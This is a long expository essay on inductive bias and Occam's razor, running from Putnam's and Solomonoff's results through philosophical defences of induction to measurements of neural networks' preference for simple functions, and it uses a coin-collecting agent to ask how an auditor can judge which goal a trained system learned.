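A learner that runs on a real computer cannot have Solomonoff's guarantee. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor converges to the right answer on every computable sequence. Given any program that outputs a probability for the next bit, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the program at each step and choosing a next bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The program then has a log loss of at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is still computable because this procedure is a program that generates it, so a predictor built on this procedure would have no loss.

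A simple prediction rule can be defeated by a sequence in which each bit is the one the rule rates less likely. For example, after n bits, of which n1 were ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (n1 + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one. This starts at one half, a tie, and we can choose 0 at every tie. After that first 0, the probability of a one falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1, which brings the probability back to one half. The sequence therefore repeats 0, 1 forever. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule does no better than chance on it. A program that detects alternation could be defeated by a different sequence, usually a less obvious one.

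Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because no program can compute it. No general method can determine which programs will keep producing output, so a program can only approximate the predictor's forecasts. The approximations eventually converge, but there is no way to tell how close they are. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the process before then. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

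Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time, so the label doesn't distinguish one method from another. He also reports a dilemma that Sven Neth poses for defenders of Solomonoff induction. They answer the problem of incomputability by appealing to computable approximations, and the problem of choosing a machine by appealing to long-run convergence. They can't rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

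### Does simplicity do any of the work?

The proof of the regret bound uses the fact that each w(i) is positive, and nothing about short programs. Sterkenburg calls the underlying property universal dominance, meaning that for each predictor in the pool, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that predictor gives it. He argues that dominance accounts for everything provably good about Solomonoff's predictor, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

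A representation theorem supports him. Feeding fair coin flips to universal machines yields the same class of predictors as mixing the pool with any computable positive weights, whether or not these favour short programs. The long-run guarantees hold even if the coin is biased. If it gives a one 90% of the time, a ten-bit program of all ones has probability 0.35 and a two-bit program of zeros has probability 0.01, so the longer program weighs 35 times as much.

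The requirement that a prior's weights add up to at most 1 gives only weak support for favoring simple programs. There are infinitely many programs, so beyond some length all the longer ones together must get very little weight. In that sense every prior over them eventually penalizes length, but it can still rank the first trillion programs in any order. A network of fixed size, with its parameters stored to finite precision, can compute only finitely many functions, so the requirement doesn't limit how its training method ranks them.

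Sterkenburg concludes that, in practice, developers should think hard about their method's particular bias and which kinds of data suit it. He accepts that networks' measured preference for compressible functions may be important, but regards it as a starting point, because a match with one compression algorithm shows only that networks prefer functions that are simple in that algorithm's language.

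### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any preference can be called "simplicity". They replace simplicity with accessibility, which measures how short the directions for obtaining something can be, given everything one already has. To obtain *Hamlet*, someone with nothing to draw on needs the full text, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a web address, and someone who owns the play needs only its title. They call everything a learner can draw on its "information vantage point".

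Formally, the vantage point is a long string q that the universal computer can consult while it runs. Write M_q for Solomonoff's predictor with access to q. If q contains an interpreter for another language, programs in that language need only a short pointer to it, so the choice of the original machine matters far less. The approach also explains why f2 looked suspicious. A learner can easily have a procedure that selects f1 after seeing only that 4 goes to 4. To select f2 that early, it would need information equivalent to the other two observations, because f2's formula contains the numbers 8 and 11. This would not be true for a learner whose library already contained f2 as a standard function.

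Their main theorem compares M_q with any rival predictor that runs on code p:

regret of M_q against the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

Here I(p : x) is the information that p contains about the data x beyond what q already supplies, measured as the number of bits by which the universal predictor would do better on x if it were given p as well as q. A universal predictor given p can run it, so it does at least as well as the rival, apart from a constant. Giving it q too worsens its performance by at most another constant. Apart from these constants, the rival's advantage over M_q is therefore at most I(p : x), and a rival can do much better than M_q only if its code already contains information about x that q does not supply. A second theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to create much of this information, even with unlimited random bits.

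This improves on the bare regret bound for predictors whose code is extremely long because it is full of random digits unrelated to the data. The bare bound allows M_q to lose to such a predictor by a huge margin, but the new bound doesn't, because those digits carry no information about x.

It answers part of Sterkenburg's challenge, because Ebtekar and colleagues can say which languages to use, namely the ones you have. They claim only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M_q, not that M_q will predict accurately. But M_q remains incomputable, and accessibility ignores running time. They remark that, given unlimited computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

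The bound has a more serious gap for goals, because it limits total regret and not the error on any particular prediction. Suppose M_q and a better predictor agree through a million training episodes. In the first new situation, M_q assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an outcome to which the better predictor assigns a probability near 1, and that outcome occurs. The total regret is about 10 bits, which an ordinary constant could cover, but all of it comes from that one prediction. M_q can therefore be completely wrong about which goal carries over to the new situation, even when the bound is negligible per episode.

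Training a network on the output of random programs, so that it learns to imitate Solomonoff induction, also leaves the original problem in place. Some researchers have done this and got good results on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training inputs were compatible with any behaviour on the rest, so the good results must come partly from a bias the network had before it saw any data.

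### Betting on track records

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher, tries to justify induction without assuming anything about the future. He applies it to prediction methods and not directly to events. His meta-inductive learner watches all the methods whose predictions it can obtain, including those of self-described clairvoyants, and predicts a weighted average of what they predict. Each method's weight grows exponentially with its past score. For m methods and n rounds, with scores between 0 and 1 and a suitable scoring rule, Schurz gives this bound:

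best method's average score − meta-inductive learner's average score ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

With 10 methods, the gap is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. These bounds hold for every sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. Copying whichever method is currently ahead has no such guarantee, because an adversary can make each leader fail as soon as the learner adopts it.

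*Meta-Induction* (Schurz 2020) also addresses sequences like Putnam's. For any method there is a world designed to defeat it, and in that world some other method predicts perfectly. The learner will shift its weight to the perfect method if it can obtain that method's predictions, but Schurz considers an inaccessible method irrelevant to what the learner ought to do. Ebtekar and colleagues took the idea of accessibility from him.

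The mathematics justifies following track records. Justifying ordinary induction takes a second, empirical step. Inductive methods have predicted better so far than their competitors, so the meta-inductive learner is justified in favouring them. Sterkenburg examined this step in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* and objected, as Schurz reports it, that the step supports using induction only now and only for the next event. Schurz accepts that the support is relative to present evidence, as it is for any scientific theory. He answers the limit to the next event by extending the predictions to events in the distant future. He grants that laws claimed to hold for all eternity need principles beyond predictive success.

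This method cannot distinguish between goals that have predicted the same behavior so far. If one forecaster thinks the coin agent's goal is to get coins and another thinks it is to reach the wall, both predict the same run in every ordinary episode, so their weights stay equal. When the coin moves to the ledge, averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance that the agent will run past the coin. If three more wall forecasters had joined the pool at the start, the figure would be 80%. The result depends on who is in the pool, so choosing this larger pool amounts to choosing a prior of 4 to 1 for the wall. Schurz's guarantee still holds, because the learner will soon adjust once the forecasters begin to disagree, but by then the agent has already acted.

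### Reflecting with the mind one has

Yudkowsky argues in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that some circularity is unavoidable and need not be vicious. He first concedes that Bayes' rule does not solve Hume's problem of induction. In his example, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the maker of the urn chose the proportion of red uniformly at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour and the balls are drawn without replacement, the chance is 7/11. The same draws lower the estimate from one half under the first prior and raise it under the second.

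Yudkowsky then imagines minds that consider simple theories less likely and expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. Asked why they keep such a disastrous prior, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He has no argument that would change their minds. He thinks people should examine Occam's razor by asking how well it works, what sort of universe would make it work, and how evolution could have produced brains that use it. They have to do this with their present reasoning, including Occam's razor, because they have nothing else. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption beyond question, because people who examine the razor this way remain willing to revise it if the examination goes badly.

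This is a weak justification, since the imagined minds can run the same loop and also end up satisfied. Yudkowsky says that natural selection would have eliminated brains like theirs, but Ebtekar and colleagues' evolutionary example shows that, without a prior bias, selection on past problems gives no information about the next one. Yudkowsky himself doubts that anyone will soon produce an argument that could persuade a mind starting from nothing.

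Yudkowsky's standard, a causal story of how a belief came to match the world, is more useful as a test, because some beliefs clearly lack such a story. He describes a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and then gives the mass of a helium atom as 20 grams. The sheet supports its own claims, but nothing about helium influenced what somebody wrote on it. An auditor can ask the same question about a training method. If the reward fits both the intended goal and an unintended one, any preference for the intended goal must come from elsewhere, such as the design of the network, earlier training on human text, or luck. The auditor can investigate the first two. If nobody can explain how the designers' intention influenced the system, the auditor has no reason to expect the system's goal to match it.

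### Simplicity as a starting point

Chen takes the position that Yudkowsky resists. He proposes that people should adopt simplicity as a basic guide to the laws of nature before any investigation, and *Laws of Physics* (2023) states that nothing else justifies this principle. One of his two main arguments starts from scientists' existing preference for Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism over a rival without fields, in which an enormously complicated law makes particles move as if the fields were there. Both theories fit every experiment, so if the preference is reasonable, simplicity must count as evidence. The other argument is that science needs induction, which can't be justified without circularity, so people have to start from some assumption. *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (2021), which Chen wrote with Sheldon Goldstein, similarly reduces the problem of induction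 to the problem of justifying our acceptance of simple laws.

A sceptic can reject the first argument by denying that the preference is reasonable, and the second argument shows at most that people who want science need some assumption of this kind. Chen argues for this one over the alternatives because it excludes the split law, which "nature is uniform" failed to do, and allows laws that change over time in a simple way.

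Chen's principle is also narrower than Occam's razor usually sounds. He holds that a simpler statement is more likely to be a law, not that it is more likely to be true. The latter claim would contradict the rules of probability. Einstein's equation, for example, is simpler than a rival law that permits every spacetime the equation permits, plus a few random ones. But the rival is true whenever the equation is, so the equation can't be more probable. Likewise, "the agent seeks coins" cannot be more probable than "the agent seeks coins or some other yellow object", even though it sounds simpler. Before giving goals weights, an auditor should rewrite overlapping entries so that at most one can be true.

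Chen thinks that no single measure of simplicity works for all laws, and that this vagueness does little harm because people agree about the clear cases. People often do agree in physics, because the rivals he considers have to specify a whole field or spacetime in detail. But "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" are about equally short in English, and nobody has a settled view of which is simpler for a network. Accepting Chen's starting point therefore doesn't tell us how to rank those two goals.

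Kevin Kelly offers another defense of the razor, arguing that preferring simpler theories is the fastest way to reach the truth, not that simplicity is a sign of truth. The notes on *Occam's Razor* describe this approach as promising but the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" as not yet compelling. Even with better definitions, a guarantee of reaching the truth quickly as more evidence arrives is little use to someone who has to judge a system before then.

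### What an auditor may claim

None of these arguments establishes that a prior is sound for every learner in every world. An auditor can still state a prior, compare it with others and test it in a particular domain, and each of these steps supports a definite claim.

Stating a prior means giving odds over a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses and the reason for those odds. If the reason is simplicity, the statement has to include the description language and the background information built into it. For example, "the intended goal has the shorter program in this language, by 12 bits" is specific enough for someone else to repeat the calculation in another language, while "the intended goal is simpler" is not. If the order of the goals changes between languages, simplicity has not determined which goal is more likely.

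People who compare their priors often don't need to agree on one. Two informative episodes in the coin game gave a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1 in favour of the coin. An auditor who wants to be 95% sure needs final odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence is enough for anyone whose prior odds for the wall were at most 81/19, or about 4.3 to 1. Any remaining disagreement is about whether the prior odds should be above that threshold, and nobody has to prove that their exact prior was right.

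Testing works best when the auditor knows where the test cases came from. Suppose an agent passes 300 levels drawn at random from a generator. An agent that failed on 1% of that generator's levels would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% for levels drawn in the same way. The auditor can make this claim without a view about simplicity, but must assume that the agent will meet such levels in use. If the generator never puts a coin in view on a ledge, the 300 passes are compatible with either goal.

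## Measure which functions a neural network prefers

An auditor who wants to know a neural network's prior odds has to measure them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on those odds. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, learned to label all its training pictures correctly and then got 85.75% of new pictures right. The researchers then gave every training picture a random label and trained the same network with the same settings. It again learned all the labels, although there was no pattern to find, but got only 9.78% of new pictures right, about what guessing would achieve.

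Many researchers had explained good generalization by limited capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. A network that cannot memorize its training data can fit it only by finding a pattern. The networks in this experiment could memorize their training data, so something else made them generalize. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For all 60,000 pictures, with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 123,000 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in their network.

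In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the random labels also rule out the explanation that networks generalize because gradient descent can reach only a small part of what they could express, since the same training procedure reached the memorizing functions. The usual aids to generalization don't explain much either. When Zhang and colleagues stopped randomly cropping the pictures and penalizing large parameters, accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. So the network could have fitted the true training labels with a function that was useless on everything else, but training produced one that worked well on new pictures.

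### Drawing random networks

The most direct way to look for the preference is to leave out training altogether. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a type of network and a finite list of inputs.
2. Give the network random parameters and write down its output on every input, as a string of zeros and ones.
3. Repeat many times and count how often each string appears, to estimate the prior P(f) of each function.
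4. Measure how complex each string is, and plot frequency against complexity.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this preference in networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The counts followed a curve on which a function's probability is about 1.1% divided by its rank, so the tenth most common function has a probability of about 0.11%. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the curve spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

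The common functions were simple ones. The researchers measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv compression method, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string, so that a repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. This stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute and which depends on a choice of language. The size of the smallest logical formula for a function gave a similar picture. The results fitted a bound from algorithmic information theory:

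P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the measured complexity, and a and b are constants for the type of network. The bound describes the form that a strong bias would take, but doesn't prove that a network has one. It also sets only an upper limit on how often a function appears, so it rules out complex functions being common but allows simple ones to be rare. Even if two rival functions are equally simple, an auditor still has to measure which one the network produces more often.

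### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between frequency and simplicity does not show that the preference for simplicity causes good generalization, because some other property of networks might cause it. To test the preference's effect, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 Boolean study, needed networks whose bias toward simplicity they could adjust. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The 2018 experiment used ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the bias toward simplicity hardly changes with the size of the random weights. With tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, larger random weights weaken the bias.

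The team drew 10^8 random ten-layer tanh networks at each of several weight sizes. They then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. When the target was simple, networks with small initial weights (a standard deviation of 1) made far fewer errors than networks with large ones (a standard deviation of 8). Both did badly when the target was very complex. The networks with small initial weights, which were more strongly biased toward simple functions, usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with large ones usually settled on a more complex function.

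The weakly biased networks still had a prior that most people would call heavily slanted. It gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. That was too little because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel:

P(complexity K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant

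A random network is then about equally likely to have any level of complexity, so the training data can determine which level the trained network has. Suppose instead that the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, and each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K). The total probability of functions of complexity K is then proportional to 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

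The researchers also used this prior to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying this likelihood by the measured prior gave a distribution over complexity that closely matched the complexity of the functions trained networks had learned, for several targets and amounts of data. The match matters because changing the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, which could have affected learning in a way unrelated to the prior.

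### Does training follow the prior?

Mingard and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient descent reaches functions about as often as their prior weight predicts. In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded how each network labelled 100 other digits. There are 2^100 ways to label those 100 digits, or about 10^30. Drawing random networks until enough of them fit all 10,000 training digits would have taken far too long, so the team used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that gives the exact prior for an infinitely wide network.

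They took a million samples from this model and trained a million networks. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the samples from the model. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of each. The trained networks averaged 1.88% errors and the samples 1.61%, so gradient descent generalized no better than random sampling from the functions that fit the training data. Agreement was similar for other training algorithms and for networks trained on film reviews.

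The probabilities of individual labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is very close on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but it may be too loose for an auditor comparing two goals. If each probability can be off by a factor of ten, measured odds of 4 to 1 are compatible with true odds anywhere from 400 to 1 in favour to 25 to 1 against. Counting trained networks is therefore safer than relying on the prior when comparing two likely functions.

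The 100 digits also came from the same collection as the training digits, but the method doesn't require this. An auditor could add inputs for which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs, train many networks, and count how many match each prediction.

### The preference depends on the design

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that all neural networks share a "simplicity bias". They took untrained networks with two inputs and one output, evaluated each on a grid of points, and plotted the outputs as pixel brightness to make a greyscale image. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a complex one like static. One of their complexity measures breaks the image into waves and averages the wave frequencies, weighted by strength. A function with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)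 / 4 = 2. Measures based on polynomial order and compressibility gave closely correlated scores.

Almost every random ReLU network was simple, however deep it was and however large its weights were. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Other components shift the preference as well:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
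| More units per layer | None |
| Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer | Weight size stops mattering |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do | Higher complexity |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless. Transformers with random weights produced simple sequences, and changing their components also changed how simple the sequences were. Different activation functions produced visibly different kinds of pattern that a single complexity score could not capture, so two designs with the same average complexity may still be biased toward different functions.

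Which functions a network should prefer depends on the task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to search for the activation function that suited each task. For image classification, the search found activation functions nearly identical to ReLU and a close variant of it. For several other tasks, it found activation functions that worked better and made the network favour more complex solutions.

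Training settings also affect which functions a network learns, at least for some tasks. In *Complexity Dynamics of Learning Systems*, DeMoss (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and measured their complexity by how far their parameters could be compressed. Complexity rose while the networks memorized their examples. If the networks were trained with regularization, which pushes them towards simpler parameters, complexity then fell and they began to answer new problems correctly. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized. Zhang and colleagues' image networks had generalized well without regularization, so a result about one task may not hold for another.

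### More data can change which feature wins

Even with the network and task fixed, the preferred solution can change with the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this with two-part description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for N pictures they already have. You first send a rule p that predicts the labels, which takes L(p) bits. You then send whatever corrections the rule needs. A label to which the rule gave probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so if the average cost per label is h(p), the expected total is

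L(p) + N × h(p)

This is a straight line in N. A crude rule has a low starting cost and a steep slope, and a precise rule has a high starting cost and a shallow slope. If the learner always chooses the rule with the lowest total, it will switch from the crude rule to the precise one when N passes

N* = [L(precise) − L(crude)] / [h(crude) − h(precise)]

The paper's running example is telling water birds from land birds. A classifier can use the bird or the background, since most photographs of water birds contain water. In an invented version, the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 90% of the training pictures, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and is right for 99%. If each rule gives its predictions a probability equal to its accuracy, encoding a label takes −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits with the background rule and 0.081 bits with the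 shape rule. The shape rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 2,300 pictures.

A third rule could use both the bird's shape and the photographer's mark. Suppose each photographer stamps pictures with one of many small marks and mostly photographs one kind of bird. Memorizing all the marks takes 20,000 bits, but combining them with the bird's shape raises accuracy on the training pictures to 99.9%.

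| Rule | Total bits, 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 1,000,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | **569** | 4,790 | 469,096 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,081 | **1,808** | 81,793 |
| Shape and photographer's mark | 20,011 | 20,114 | **31,408** |

The designers want the second rule, but the learner follows it only when trained on between about 2,300 and 274,000 pictures. With fewer pictures it relies on the background, and with more it relies partly on the marks, which will mislead it when a new photographer joins. Collecting more data of the same kind can therefore move a system away from the intended rule as well as towards it.

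If water appeared behind every water bird and no land bird, the background rule would make no errors, and the formula would never predict the longer rule, however many pictures were added. The same applies to the coin game. While the coin is always at the wall, "reach the wall" and "reach the coin" fit the data equally well, so the formula predicts whichever has the shorter description at every N. Only examples that separate the two goals, such as levels with the coin away from the wall, can change that prediction.

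Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and it could use the digit's shape, a colour that partly matched the answer, or a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. The researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. They compared the dataset size at which the formula predicted a switch with the size at which trained networks actually changed which feature they relied on most, and found a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, using some of both features near the switch, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change.

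To find L for a feature, the researchers shuffled everything else in the pictures, trained the same kind of network on growing amounts of this data, and added up the extra prediction errors it made before it had learned the feature. A feature is "simple" in this sense if this learner needs few examples to learn it. The researchers didn't have to choose a description language, because the learner fills that role. But the theory therefore predicts which feature will win from how quickly the network learns each one alone, without explaining why colour is easier than shape. Testers can apply it only to features they have thought of and can isolate.

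### Why should simple functions generalize?

These experiments show that many networks prefer simple functions, and that the preference helps when the target is simple. It is tempting to conclude that networks generalize because they follow Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves an explanatory gap. Statistical learning theory does contain theorems that link simplicity to generalization, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. The simplest of them, which DeMoss quotes, covers a finite class H and n training examples drawn at random from the same source as the new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

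true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a class of 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022. A function that makes no training errors will then be wrong on at most about 2% of new cases. The theorem depends only on the number of functions in the class, so this bound holds even if all 1,000 are very complicated. If the class can label n examples in every possible way, as Zhang and colleagues' networks could, it contains at least 2^n functions, even with only two labels. The last term is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, which makes the guarantee useless because guessing at random between two labels is wrong only 50% of the time.

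In the newer explanations, the class is huge, but training picks a simple member of it. An individual function counts as simple to the extent that it is smooth, has small parameters or can be compressed. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects any of these properties to generalization. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like a familiar rule of method. These measures of simplicity also depend on the choice of encoding, and so does a count of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but varying it is enough to fit any labels on suitably chosen sets of points of any size.

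Compression bounds seem to fill the gap. Naming one of |H| functions takes log₂|H| bits, so the theorem above already assigns every function a description of the same length. A code can give some functions shorter names than others, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees the data. If a function's name has L bits, L × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the formula. Suppose a network with no training errors on 50,000 pictures compresses to 5,000 bits. The bound on its true error is then about 19%. If the pictures had random labels in ten classes, naming a function that fitted them would take at least 166,000 bits on average, and the bound would exceed 100%. The theorem applies to an individual function, and its guarantee is stronger when the function's description is shorter.

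Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. Whether they are short depends on the learning problem, and the researchers who derive the bounds have to appeal to the structure of real datasets to explain it. The answer seems right about explanation, because the theorem holds for any code, including one that gives bizarre functions short names. A bizarre function would have the same guarantee if someone gave it a short name before seeing the data and it then fitted. But a tight bound already computed for a compressed network is still a real guarantee about new cases from the same source, whatever made the network compressible.

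In practice, tight bounds are hard to get. None of DeMoss's bounds for the arithmetic networks were tight enough to be informative, even for the networks that generalized. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether such theory applies to practical networks.

The Boolean experiments largely withstand the objection, because Mingard and colleagues credit structured data as well as the networks' bias, and their own results show that the bias fails on complex targets. But they still need to explain why real data should be simple in the relevant sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation may be that people can introduce simple patterns when they collect and organize data. If so, some of those patterns will be accidents of how the data was collected. For example, the generator that placed every coin at the right-hand wall created a simple pattern that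 was the wrong one to learn.

The gap is even wider for goals, because all these theorems assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Even the tightest bound therefore does not cover levels with the coin on a ledge.

### Large and pretrained networks

Most of these measurements come from small networks trained from scratch. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases introduced by training, beyond the preference for simplicity that random networks already have. In particular, a network learns during training which features of its input to represent, and researchers understand that process much less well than the preference for simplicity.

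Simplicity is hard to measure. One existing method gradually blends one image into another and adds up how much the model's output changes along the way. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) showed that this method can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. They studied CLIP, a family of large models that OpenAI pretrained to match images with text. When they smoothed the activation functions of one fine-tuned CLIP model to strengthen its simplicity bias, the existing method's score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They also measured the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image features to its sensitivity to fine detail. This ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, although it rose less evenly in a larger model of the same type.

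Chang and colleagues found that a stronger bias correlated with better accuracy on images from new sources, while a weaker one correlated with better resistance to images that an attacker had altered to fool that particular model. Anyone predicting behaviour out of distribution therefore has to specify how the new inputs will differ from the training data.

Each method has its own weaknesses outside the setting in which researchers developed it:

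| Measurement | Large network | Pretrained network | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the functions of random networks | The same function almost never recurs, so the count needs approximations | Training no longer starts from random weights | Covers only the inputs on the list |
| Count the functions of trained networks | Every count costs a full training run | Repeated fine-tuning misses whatever another pretraining run would have changed | Covers only the inputs on the list |
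| Score complexity | Output size can hide small differences | Models trained on similar data get similar scores | A score does not identify which rule the network learned |
| Infer description length from learning speed | Each feature needs many training runs | Pretraining makes some features cheaper, so old costs no longer apply | Covers only features the tester can isolate |
| Compute a generalization bound | Often too loose to be informative | The code has to be independent of the examples, which pretraining may have included | Assumes that new cases come from the training source |

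Counting trained networks is the easiest of these methods to adapt to a large pretrained model. The auditor fine-tunes the model repeatedly from its pretrained weights, changing the order of the data each time, and tests every copy on inputs where the hypotheses disagree. If 20 runs all favour the same hypothesis, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such runs would favour another. The result applies to this model, fine-tuning data and set of test inputs, and the method requires no measure of simplicity.

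## Probe what a learned world model assumes about what it has not seen

Repeated fine-tuning can also show what a pretrained model assumes about the hidden workings of its environment. A network may predict the next event in a sequence very well while relying on a wrong account of what produces the events. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called the inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes the network on a little data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the network treats two situations as equivalent, what it learns about one should carry over to the other.

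### How the probe works

The auditor begins with a candidate world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board, so two lists that lead to the same board share a state. In the simplest version of the probe, the outputs are zeros and ones:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 by flipping a coin.
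2. Draw 100 inputs and attach to each the label of its state. This makes a small dataset consistent with the candidate, because the label depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new coin flips until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Take pairs of inputs and count how often the copies give both the same prediction.

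The probe doesn't score accuracy, because a small dataset may leave several correct ways to extrapolate. It measures whether the predictions follow the candidate's states. Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D makes for input x. The probe reports two quantities:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that x and x′ share a state)

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that x and x′ have different states)

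R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state. A network that predicts 1 for everything has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so an auditor needs both. When coin flips assign outputs to states, two different states get the same output half the time, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of only about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both quantities so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. For numerical outputs such as forces, they compare the network with an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state directly.

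### Good orbits and no law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

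In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers built 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. Although the network predicted the orbits, it had no inductive bias towards the quantities that explain them.

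The researchers then tested the network on gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The team also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true state and copied the force from the two most similar examples led to Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

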